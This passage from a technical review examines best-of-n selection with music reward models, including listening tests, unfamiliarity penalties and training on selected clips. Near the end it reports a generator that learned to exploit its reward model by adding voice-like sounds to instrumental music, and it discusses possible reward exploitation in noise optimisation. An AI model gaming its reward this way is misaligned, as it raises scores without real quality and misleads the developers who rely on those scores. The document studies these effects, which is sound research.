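When the researchers varied the penalty's weight on GSM8K from 0 (reward only) to 1 (penalty only), accuracy at n = 512 was 80 to 81% for every weight from 0.6 upwards. Using the reward model's own features as the prediction target was essential. With a randomly initialised network as the target, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 75%. A more accurate predictor did not help, because it reproduced the features of unusual outputs too well to flag them.

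On MATH-500 and BBH-Hard, the penalty did better without the reward model than with it. The researchers conclude that the reward model's scores were misleading on these harder problems. The penalty may also have worked partly as a format check. In their examples, high-scoring wrong answers are long and ignore the required format, while the penalty favours answers that follow it. Favouring the right format is useful when a program marks the answers, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty would help select a better summary or song.

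The main objection to penalising unfamiliarity is that unusual outputs can be excellent. The penalty favours whatever the generator normally produces, which in music could mean the blandest clip. The researchers argue that caution is less restrictive than Huang and colleagues' rule because it assesses each output separately, using features relevant to the reward. They also prove that, in a simplified model, caution's advantage over best-of-n grows with √(log n). However, in that model true quality depends only on features the reward model scores correctly, and all errors come from other features. An unfamiliar feature can therefore never improve an output, so the proof does not resolve the objection.

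### Six candidates, one of them overrated

The following invented example shows how the rules differ. Clip D is badly distorted, but the reward model gives it the highest score. Clip F is unusual and very good. The last column is the unfamiliarity penalty.

| Clip | Average listener rating (1 to 5) | Reward score | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| C | 2.2 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
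| D | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| E | 3.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| F | 4.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

For pessimistic rejection sampling, assume that the rule keeps drawing from these six clips until it accepts one.

| Rule | Clip returned | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Any, equally often | 3.15 |
| Ordinary best-of-6 | D | 2.00 |
| Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 | D 32%, F 26%, B 21%, others 21% | 3.27 |
| Pessimistic rejection sampling, β = 1 | D 31%, F 27%, B 24%, others 18% | 3.35 |
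| Random choice from the top three (M = 2) | D, F or B, equally often | 3.43 |
| Reward score minus penalty, w = 1 | B | 3.90 |
| Penalty alone | C | 2.20 |

Soft best-of-n, rejection sampling and the top-three rule still return D about a third of the time. They use only the scores, so they can limit the damage from D but cannot detect it. The penalised score also uses information about each clip, and it ranks B first with an adjusted score of 1.1, ahead of F at 0.5 and D at 0.1.

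The penalty also lowers the score of F, the listeners' favourite, enough that no weight w selects it. D wins for w below about 0.29, and B wins above that. If D had a common kind of distortion and a penalty of only 0.3, it would win even with w = 1. The penalty thus protects against errors on unfamiliar outputs, but not against a familiar flaw that the reward model scores highly.

### Simpler safeguards

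A developer who trusts the reward model to identify failures, but not to rank good outputs, can discard the lowest-scored half of the candidates and return a random one of the rest. This is Sriraman and Block's rule with M = 2. With ten candidates and an accuracy of 71%, the expected gain is 0.45 SD, about half that of best-of-10. But no output becomes more than about twice as likely as it would be without selection, and people hear more variety. If the reward model can only separate the better half of outputs from the worse half, the rule loses nothing when there are many candidates. It does little to filter out bad clips that score highly, such as D.

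Another option is to abstain when the top score is only slightly ahead of the next. In the example, D leads F by 0.2, which means a predicted preference of 55%. A developer who requires 60%, a lead of about 0.4, would pass the choice to a person, who could pick F. Abstaining helps only if the fallback chooses better than the reward model. Choosing randomly between two clips with nearly equal scores changes little, because the scores predict that they are about equally good.

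Abstention also fails to catch the most overrated outputs, since these often lead by a wide margin. If D had scored 3.0, it would have passed easily. The threshold also depends on calibration, and TuneJury was overconfident on recent votes even at large margins.

Checking the winner with a second measure works better against overrated outputs. If the winner fails, the next-highest-scoring candidate is checked, and so on until one passes. The check might be a detector for silence or distortion, a count of wrong words in the vocals, or a reward model with a different encoder and different training labels. In the six-clip example, if a distortion detector rejects D but accepts F, F is selected.

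Even an imperfect check can help a lot. Suppose a check in the rare-flaw example catches 80% of flawed outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of the others, regardless of their quality. At n = 32, the chance of returning a flawed output falls from 28% to 6%, and expected quality rises from 0.09 SD to about 0.98 SD. The benefit depends on the check making different errors from the reward model. A second reward model trained on the same votes might approve the outputs that the first one overrates.

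Once a developer uses a measure to select outputs, that measure can no longer provide independent evidence that selection improved them. If the developer uses a distortion detector to reject some winners, the remaining ones will score well on that detector even if listeners hear no difference. The developer then needs a different measure or human listeners for the evaluation.

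## Best-of-n selection in music generation

Researchers have tried best-of-n on six music generators, with CMI-RM or TuneJury as the reward model. The selected clips usually scored better on other automatic measures too, at least up to about eight candidates. There is much less evidence from listeners. In a listening test with 50 prompts, people preferred the best of ten clips to the best of three for one generator but not for another.

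### Automatic scores for CMI-RM's selections

Ma and colleagues tested MusicGen-small and Stable Audio Open Small on prompts from MusicCaps, a collection of music clips with written descriptions. For each prompt, they kept the one clip out of ten with the highest average of CMI-RM's two scores, which they label "Top-10".

They then scored the selected clips with Audiobox-Aesthetics, SongEval-RM and MuQ-MuLan, which here measures how similar a clip is to its prompt.

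| Generator | n | MuQ-MuLan similarity | Audiobox enjoyment | Audiobox usefulness | SongEval musicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-small | 1 | 0.298 | 6.05 | 6.99 | 2.14 |
| MusicGen-small | 3 | 0.323 | 6.41 | 7.26 | 2.21 |
| MusicGen-small | 10 | 0.339 | 6.65 | 7.42 | 2.27 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 1 | 0.293 | 5.57 | 7.17 | 2.06 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 3 | 0.301 | 5.73 | 7.25 | 2.08 |
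| Stable Audio Open Small | 10 | 0.307 | 5.80 | 7.29 | 2.09 |

Every score rose with n for both generators, so CMI-RM's choices agree to some extent with those of other models. The number of prompts is 2,183 in the main text but 2,800 in the appendix. The appendix figure may be an error, since the researchers started from 2,800 Music Arena records.

Some of the four measures are more independent of CMI-RM than others. CMI-RM computes its scores from MuQ-MuLan's features, so the rise in MuQ-MuLan similarity is expected. SongEval-RM uses an encoder from the same family. The Audiobox scores are therefore probably the best evidence in the table.

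Ma and colleagues conclude that the gains for Stable Audio Open Small begin to level off. Most of this leveling off is ordinary diminishing returns. If scores are normally distributed, best-of-3 should achieve 55% of the gain of best-of-10. The actual share was 54 to 62% for MusicGen-small and 57 to 71% for Stable Audio Open Small, depending on the measure. The two generators differ more in the size of their gains, with Stable Audio Open Small gaining only about 25 to 40% as much as MusicGen-small on each measure.

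### The listening test

For each of 50 prompts, Ma and colleagues asked people to compare four clips in pairs: a real recording, a single generated sample, the best of three samples and the best of ten. Six pairs per prompt make 300 comparisons, apparently for each generator. They split ties equally and used a one-sided binomial test, which gives the probability of at least the observed number of wins if listeners were choosing at random.

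The last column of the table shows roughly how many wins out of 50 would produce each p-value if every comparison had a winner. These win counts are calculated from the p-values, not taken from the paper.

| Generator | Comparison | p-value | Implied wins out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-small | Best of ten over best of three | 0.016 | 33 |
| MusicGen-small | Best of three over single sample | 0.101 | 30 |
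| Stable Audio Open Small | Best of ten over best of three | 0.890 | 21 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | Best of three over single sample | 0.239 | 28 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | Real recording over best of ten | 0.003 | 35 |
| Both | Real recording over single sample | 0.0001 | 38 |

Listeners preferred the real recordings to every kind of generated clip, including the best of ten. Only one of the four comparisons between generated clips is significant before correcting for multiple tests, and a Bonferroni correction raises its p-value from 0.016 to about 0.06.

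The MusicGen-small results are still close to what a useful reward model should produce. With a pairwise accuracy of 71%, the normal model predicts that the best of ten beats the best of three about 63% of the time, compared with the 66% implied by the results. It predicts that the best of three beats a single sample about 65% of the time, compared with an implied 60%.

For Stable Audio Open Small, the best of ten won an implied 21 of 50 comparisons, well below the 31 or 32 that the same model predicts. The difference is unlikely to be chance, and listeners may even have slightly preferred the best of three. The best of ten may have brought no gain because this generator's candidates are all similar in quality, which would also fit the small gains in the automatic scores. If listeners did prefer the best of three, that would suggest that CMI-RM's highest scores are misleading for this generator,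 but 50 comparisons are too few to establish this.

The listed significance tests don't include the best of ten against a single sample, although developers would care about that comparison most and it is the easiest to get a clear result from. If CMI-RM were 71% accurate on clips from one generator, the best of ten would win about 76% of the time, and a test with 50 comparisons would almost always detect the difference. If accuracy fell to 62% because the clips were more alike, the win rate would be about 66%, and the same test would still detect the difference about two-thirds of the time.

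The missing test matters because the whole increase in n can be worthwhile even if neither step is significant. For MusicGen-small, listeners leaned towards the larger n at both steps, so they would probably show a clear preference for the best of ten over a single sample. For Stable Audio Open Small, the two steps gave opposite results, and it is unclear whether selection improved anything.

### TuneJury's selections from up to 32 candidates

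Kim and colleagues tested values of n up to 32 with TuneJury as the reward model. They used larger generators: MusicGen with 1.5 and 3.3 billion parameters, AudioLDM 2 and ACE-Step Turbo. They took 100 prompts from the Song Describer Dataset, which pairs 706 real tracks with descriptions, and added "high quality instrumental music" to the start of each prompt.

The table shows the average reward of the selected clips and their CLAP score, which measures how similar a clip is to its prompt.

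| Generator | Reward, n = 1 | Reward, n = 8 | Reward, n = 32 | CLAP, n = 1 | CLAP, n = 8 | CLAP, n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-medium | 0.314 | 0.999 | 1.332 | 0.380 | 0.397 | 0.404 |
| MusicGen-large | 0.385 | 1.053 | 1.370 | 0.386 | 0.400 | 0.392 |
| AudioLDM 2 | −0.815 | 0.241 | 0.425 | 0.264 | 0.307 | 0.297 |
| ACE-Step Turbo | −0.751 | 0.851 | 1.206 | 0.139 | 0.213 | 0.204 |

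Best-of-n selection necessarily raises the reward but not the CLAP score, so the CLAP score's increase up to n = 8 suggests that the samples TuneJury scores highest also match their prompts somewhat better. This evidence is only partly independent, because TuneJury takes the same CLAP features as input. Beyond n = 8, the CLAP score fell slightly for three of the four generators, while the reward kept rising.

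Choosing a better generator can matter more than choosing among many samples. By TuneJury's own scores, AudioLDM 2 needed 16 candidates to match the average single clip from MusicGen-medium. Single clips from ACE-Step Turbo scored almost as low as those from AudioLDM 2, but it needed only four candidates to beat a single MusicGen clip because its clips vary much more in score.

A selected clip that gets a higher reward than real music is not necessarily as good as real music. TuneJury gives the 706 real tracks in the Song Describer Dataset an average score of 1.18. With 32 candidates, the selected clips from both MusicGen versions and ACE-Step Turbo averaged higher. The comparison is rough because Kim and colleagues scored the real tracks in full and without prompts. TuneJury is also known to underrate real music, and listeners in the CMI-RM test preferred real recordings even to selected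 clips.

Kim and colleagues evaluated the selected clips with the reward, the CLAP score and measures of similarity to real music, but not with listeners. They also published audio examples.

### Similarity to real music

Distributional measures compare a set of generated clips with a set of real recordings. They can't be used for best-of-n because they can't score a single clip, but they can show whether selection makes the output as a whole more or less like real music.

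The most common one is Fréchet audio distance (FAD). An encoder turns every clip into a vector, and researchers calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the vectors in each set. The distance between generated set g and real set r is

FAD = |μ_g − μ_r|² + trace( Σ_g + Σ_r − 2(Σ_g Σ_r)^½ )

Fréchet audio distance (FAD) is zero when both sets of audio embeddings have the same mean and covariance. The result depends on the encoder, so researchers name it, as in FAD-CLAP and FAD-MERT.

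MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD) instead sorts the vectors into clusters and compares the share of each set's vectors in each cluster. This gives a similarity score, MAUVE, between 0 and 1, and MAD is −ln(MAUVE). MAD is 0 when the two sets have identical shares in every cluster.

Kim and colleagues calculated all three measures against the 706 real tracks. Lower values mean greater similarity.

| Generator | FAD-CLAP, n = 1 to 32 | FAD-MERT, n = 1 to 32 | MAD, n = 1 to 32 | Lowest MAD |
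|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-medium | 0.411 to 0.372 | 3.88 to 4.60 | 1.35 to 1.22 | 1.22 at n = 32 |
| MusicGen-large | 0.382 to 0.381 | 3.91 to 4.74 | 0.77 to 0.72 | 0.72 at n = 32 |
| AudioLDM 2 | 0.755 to 0.673 | 7.56 to 4.99 | 2.28 to 1.25 | 0.84 at n = 8 |
| ACE-Step Turbo | 0.725 to 0.581 | 6.36 to 3.88 | 4.96 to 2.83 | 2.36 at n = 16 |

The two weaker generators moved clearly closer to real music on all three measures. The two MusicGen versions moved further away on FAD-MERT, while their scores on the other two measures changed little or improved. FAD-MERT and MAD gave different results for MusicGen even though they use the same encoder.

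For AudioLDM 2 and ACE-Step Turbo, MAD reached its lowest value before n = 32 and then rose. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a drift away from the real music. They rule out the explanation that the selected clips had become too similar, because the average distance between them increased by 39% and 66% from n = 1 to n = 32.

However, the drift may be partly noise. MAD rose by 0.42 for AudioLDM 2 after n = 8 and by 0.47 for ACE-Step Turbo after n = 16, but MusicGen-medium had a larger rise of 0.63 between n = 1 and n = 4 that later reversed. For ACE-Step Turbo, FAD-MERT kept improving up to n = 32, which is hard to reconcile with a real drift.

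A set of 100 clips is small for these measures. A covariance matrix for 512-number CLAP vectors has over 131,000 distinct entries, too many to determine from 100 clips. Kim and colleagues consider FAD-CLAP unreliable for 30 clips for this reason, and the problem is smaller but still present at 100. They recommend reporting several distributional measures together, which would reveal disagreements like these, but only listeners could determine which measure is right.

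### Why one experiment levelled off

Kim and colleagues offer three explanations for why their reward rose steadily while the reward Ma and colleagues reported levelled off. They measured the same reward they used for selection, while Ma and colleagues used other models. They also kept the top clip instead of averaging the top k, and their generators were larger and produced more varied candidates.

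The first explanation is enough by itself, since the selected reward has to rise. The second seems to be a misunderstanding, because Ma and colleagues also kept a single clip. The third is plausible for ACE-Step Turbo, but comparing these two experiments cannot test it because they differ in their reward models, prompts and measures.

The experiments agree better when results are judged by measures other than the reward used for selection. In the TuneJury experiment, CLAP scores stopped improving at about n = 8 for most generators. In the CMI-RM experiment, listeners found no improvement beyond n = 3 for one of two generators. In both cases, a developer who looked only at the reward used for selection would have kept adding candidates after these improvements stopped.

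### Optimising the starting noise

With a diffusion generator, a developer can search for better starting noise instead of drawing more samples. DITTO, the method that Kim and colleagues adapted, generates a clip, scores it and calculates how small changes to the noise would affect the score. It then adjusts the noise to raise the score and repeats. The generator's parameters stay fixed, as in best-of-n, but the search can reach clips that random sampling would almost never produce.

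Kim and colleagues ran five rounds of this with TuneJury on two generators:

| Generator | Prompts | Reward | MAD | CLAP score | Prompts with a higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | 100 | −0.978 to 0.578 | 4.26 to 2.05 | 0.150 to 0.193 | 100 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 30 | 0.159 to 0.404 | 1.07 to 1.57 | 0.196 to 0.189 | 19 |

TangoFlux improved on every measure. Its clips had very low scores to begin with, so the gains may come mostly from removing obvious faults. For Stable Audio Open Small, the reward rose while the other two measures got worse, which Kim and colleagues call a classic case of reward exploitation.

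The evidence for exploitation is weak. The reward rose for 19 of 30 prompts, and at least that many would rise about 10% of the time if rises and falls were equally likely. The CLAP score hardly changed. Kim and colleagues note that whether MAD rises or falls for this generator depends on the software version.

Optimising the noise isn't necessarily stronger than best-of-n. Stable Audio Open Small gained 0.245 from it, about what MusicGen-medium gained from choosing between two candidates (0.256). TangoFlux gained 1.56, which is more than AudioLDM 2 gained from 32 candidates but less than ACE-Step Turbo did. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same generator with the same amount of computation. Optimising the noise also requires access to the generator's internals and a lot of memory.

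### Training on the selected clips

Kim and colleagues used TuneJury to pick the best 90 of 900 clips generated by FluxAudio-S, a model with only 120 million parameters, and then trained the model on those 90 clips, a method called expert iteration. They tried three learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model.

| Training | Reward | MAD | CLAP score | Prompts with a higher reward |
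|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.262 | 1.76 | 0.092 | |
| One round, low rate | −0.096 | 2.05 | 0.111 | 67 of 100 |
| One round, medium rate | 0.107 | 2.04 | 0.120 | 73 of 100 |
| One round, high rate | 0.154 | 2.43 | 0.116 | 75 of 100 |
| Three rounds, low rate | −0.427 | 2.74 | 0.111 | 41 of 100 |

One round of training on the selected clips raised the reward and the CLAP score but made the output less like the real tracks. The 90 selected clips had an average reward of 0.728, almost a full point above the untrained generator. Even at the highest learning rate, the trained generator achieved only about 40% of that increase. This result may be optimistic, because the researchers tested the generator on the same 100 prompts they had used for the training clips.

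Repeating the process for three rounds left the reward lower than before any training. This isn't overoptimisation in the usual sense, because the reward itself fell. Kim and colleagues suggest that each round trained the generator on a narrower range of its own clips, with nothing to restore the lost variety. Best-of-n cannot deteriorate this way because it doesn't change the generator.

Kim and colleagues also argue that the conflict between reward and MAD is evidence that TuneJury measures a real preference, because random noise would not produce such a consistent pattern. This argument is weak because training a generator to make louder clips could also raise a loudness score and move the output away from real music, but that would not show that listeners prefer loud clips.

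MusicRL is the best-known example of stronger optimisation in music. Its developers used reinforcement learning and had about 17 times as many human comparisons as TuneJury's training set. Ma and colleagues list MusicRL among the systems that remain closed-source, so outside researchers can't use its reward model for best-of-n to measure how much of MusicRL's improvement they could get from selection alone.

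### The ICME 2026 challenge entry

Several of TuneJury's developers combined its reward with other techniques for a competition at ICME 2026, a multimedia conference. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes their entry, which competed in a category for generators with at most 500 million parameters. CMI-RewardBench's two lead authors, Yinghao Ma and Haiwen Xia, worked on both TuneJury and this entry, so the three projects are not independent.

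The team trained a version of FluxAudio-S from scratch on about 535,000 ten-second clips. It received each clip's TuneJury score as an extra input, so that users could later request a high-scoring clip. The team then applied expert iteration, followed by a short training stage on pairs of clips that differed in CLAP score. They measured the result after each stage on 100 prompts:

| Stage | FAD-CLAP | CLAP score | Reward |
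|---|---|---|---|
| Original FluxAudio-S | 0.600 | 0.230 | −0.392 |
| Training with the score as input | 0.468 | 0.262 | 0.028 |
| Expert iteration | 0.432 | 0.290 | 0.524 |
| Final submission | 0.424 | 0.285 | 0.533 |
| Final submission, different random seed | 0.437 | 0.300 | 0.550 |

After the initial training, expert iteration made the biggest difference. The later changes had less effect than changing the random seed. Unlike in the TuneJury experiment, expert iteration raised the reward without making the output less like real music, at least as measured by FAD-CLAP.

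Two differences in method may explain this. The team ranked about 630 generated clips by an equal mix of reward and CLAP score, so a clip needed more than a high reward to be selected. They also mixed the best 64 clips into the original training data instead of training on them alone. Kim and colleagues suggest both precautions in the TuneJury paper. However, the two experiments measured similarity to real music differently, and FAD-CLAP often disagreed with MAD in the best-of-n tests.

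It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the selected clips. Even with each one repeated five times, they made up only about 0.06% of the mixed training data. The stage included 30,000 further training steps on the mixture and a final 5,000 steps on selected clips alone. A control run with the same number of steps but no selected clips would show how much the selection contributed.

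The entry had a FAD of 0.498 and a CLAP score of 0.270 on the organisers' hidden test. A language-model judge gave it 0.763 for how well it covered the concepts in the prompts. The challenge used only these automatic measures, so the results don't show whether people liked the music more.

### Voice-like artefacts and favoured instruments

When the challenge team trained a generator with TuneJury scores for complete recordings, including vocals, it learned to exploit TuneJury by adding voice-like sounds to instrumental music, which raised the reward. Its FAD-CLAP against instrumental music was 0.515, while an otherwise identical generator trained with scores for the instrumental parts alone reached 0.337. The final system still produced some voice-like sounds, so the team ran a vocal-removal program three times on every clip.

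Best-of-n can pick candidates that contain such sounds more often, but it cannot teach a generator to add them. A developer who wants instrumental music could remove any vocals before scoring, or reject candidates in which a detector finds a voice. In the TuneJury best-of-n experiment, FAD-CLAP against instrumental tracks improved or stayed level as n grew, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely there.

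TuneJury's scores also differ between instruments. Kim and colleagues scored 20,000 clips from OpenMIC, a dataset with instrument labels. The average scores for guitar, piano, ukulele, violin and mandolin were between −0.56 and −0.43, while those for voice, drums and synthesizer were between −1.53 and −1.10. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in the recordings.

A gap of roughly 0.8 points is large compared with the spread in reward among MusicGen's clips for one prompt, which has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, judging by how quickly the reward rises with n. If only half of the gap carried over to a prompt for which guitar and synthesizer clips were equally common and equally good, the highest-scoring of ten candidates would be a guitar clip about 80% of the time. If the instrument matters, naming it in the prompt and rejecting clips without it would keep the reward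 model from determining which instrument is used.

A full song with one bad passage could still be selected on its overall score. When Kim and colleagues scored eight real tracks in overlapping ten-second windows, the lowest-scoring window in each track averaged −1.53, while the complete tracks averaged 0.03. Developers could also score each window and reject songs whose worst window falls below a minimum, but neither experiment tested whether listeners would prefer the result.
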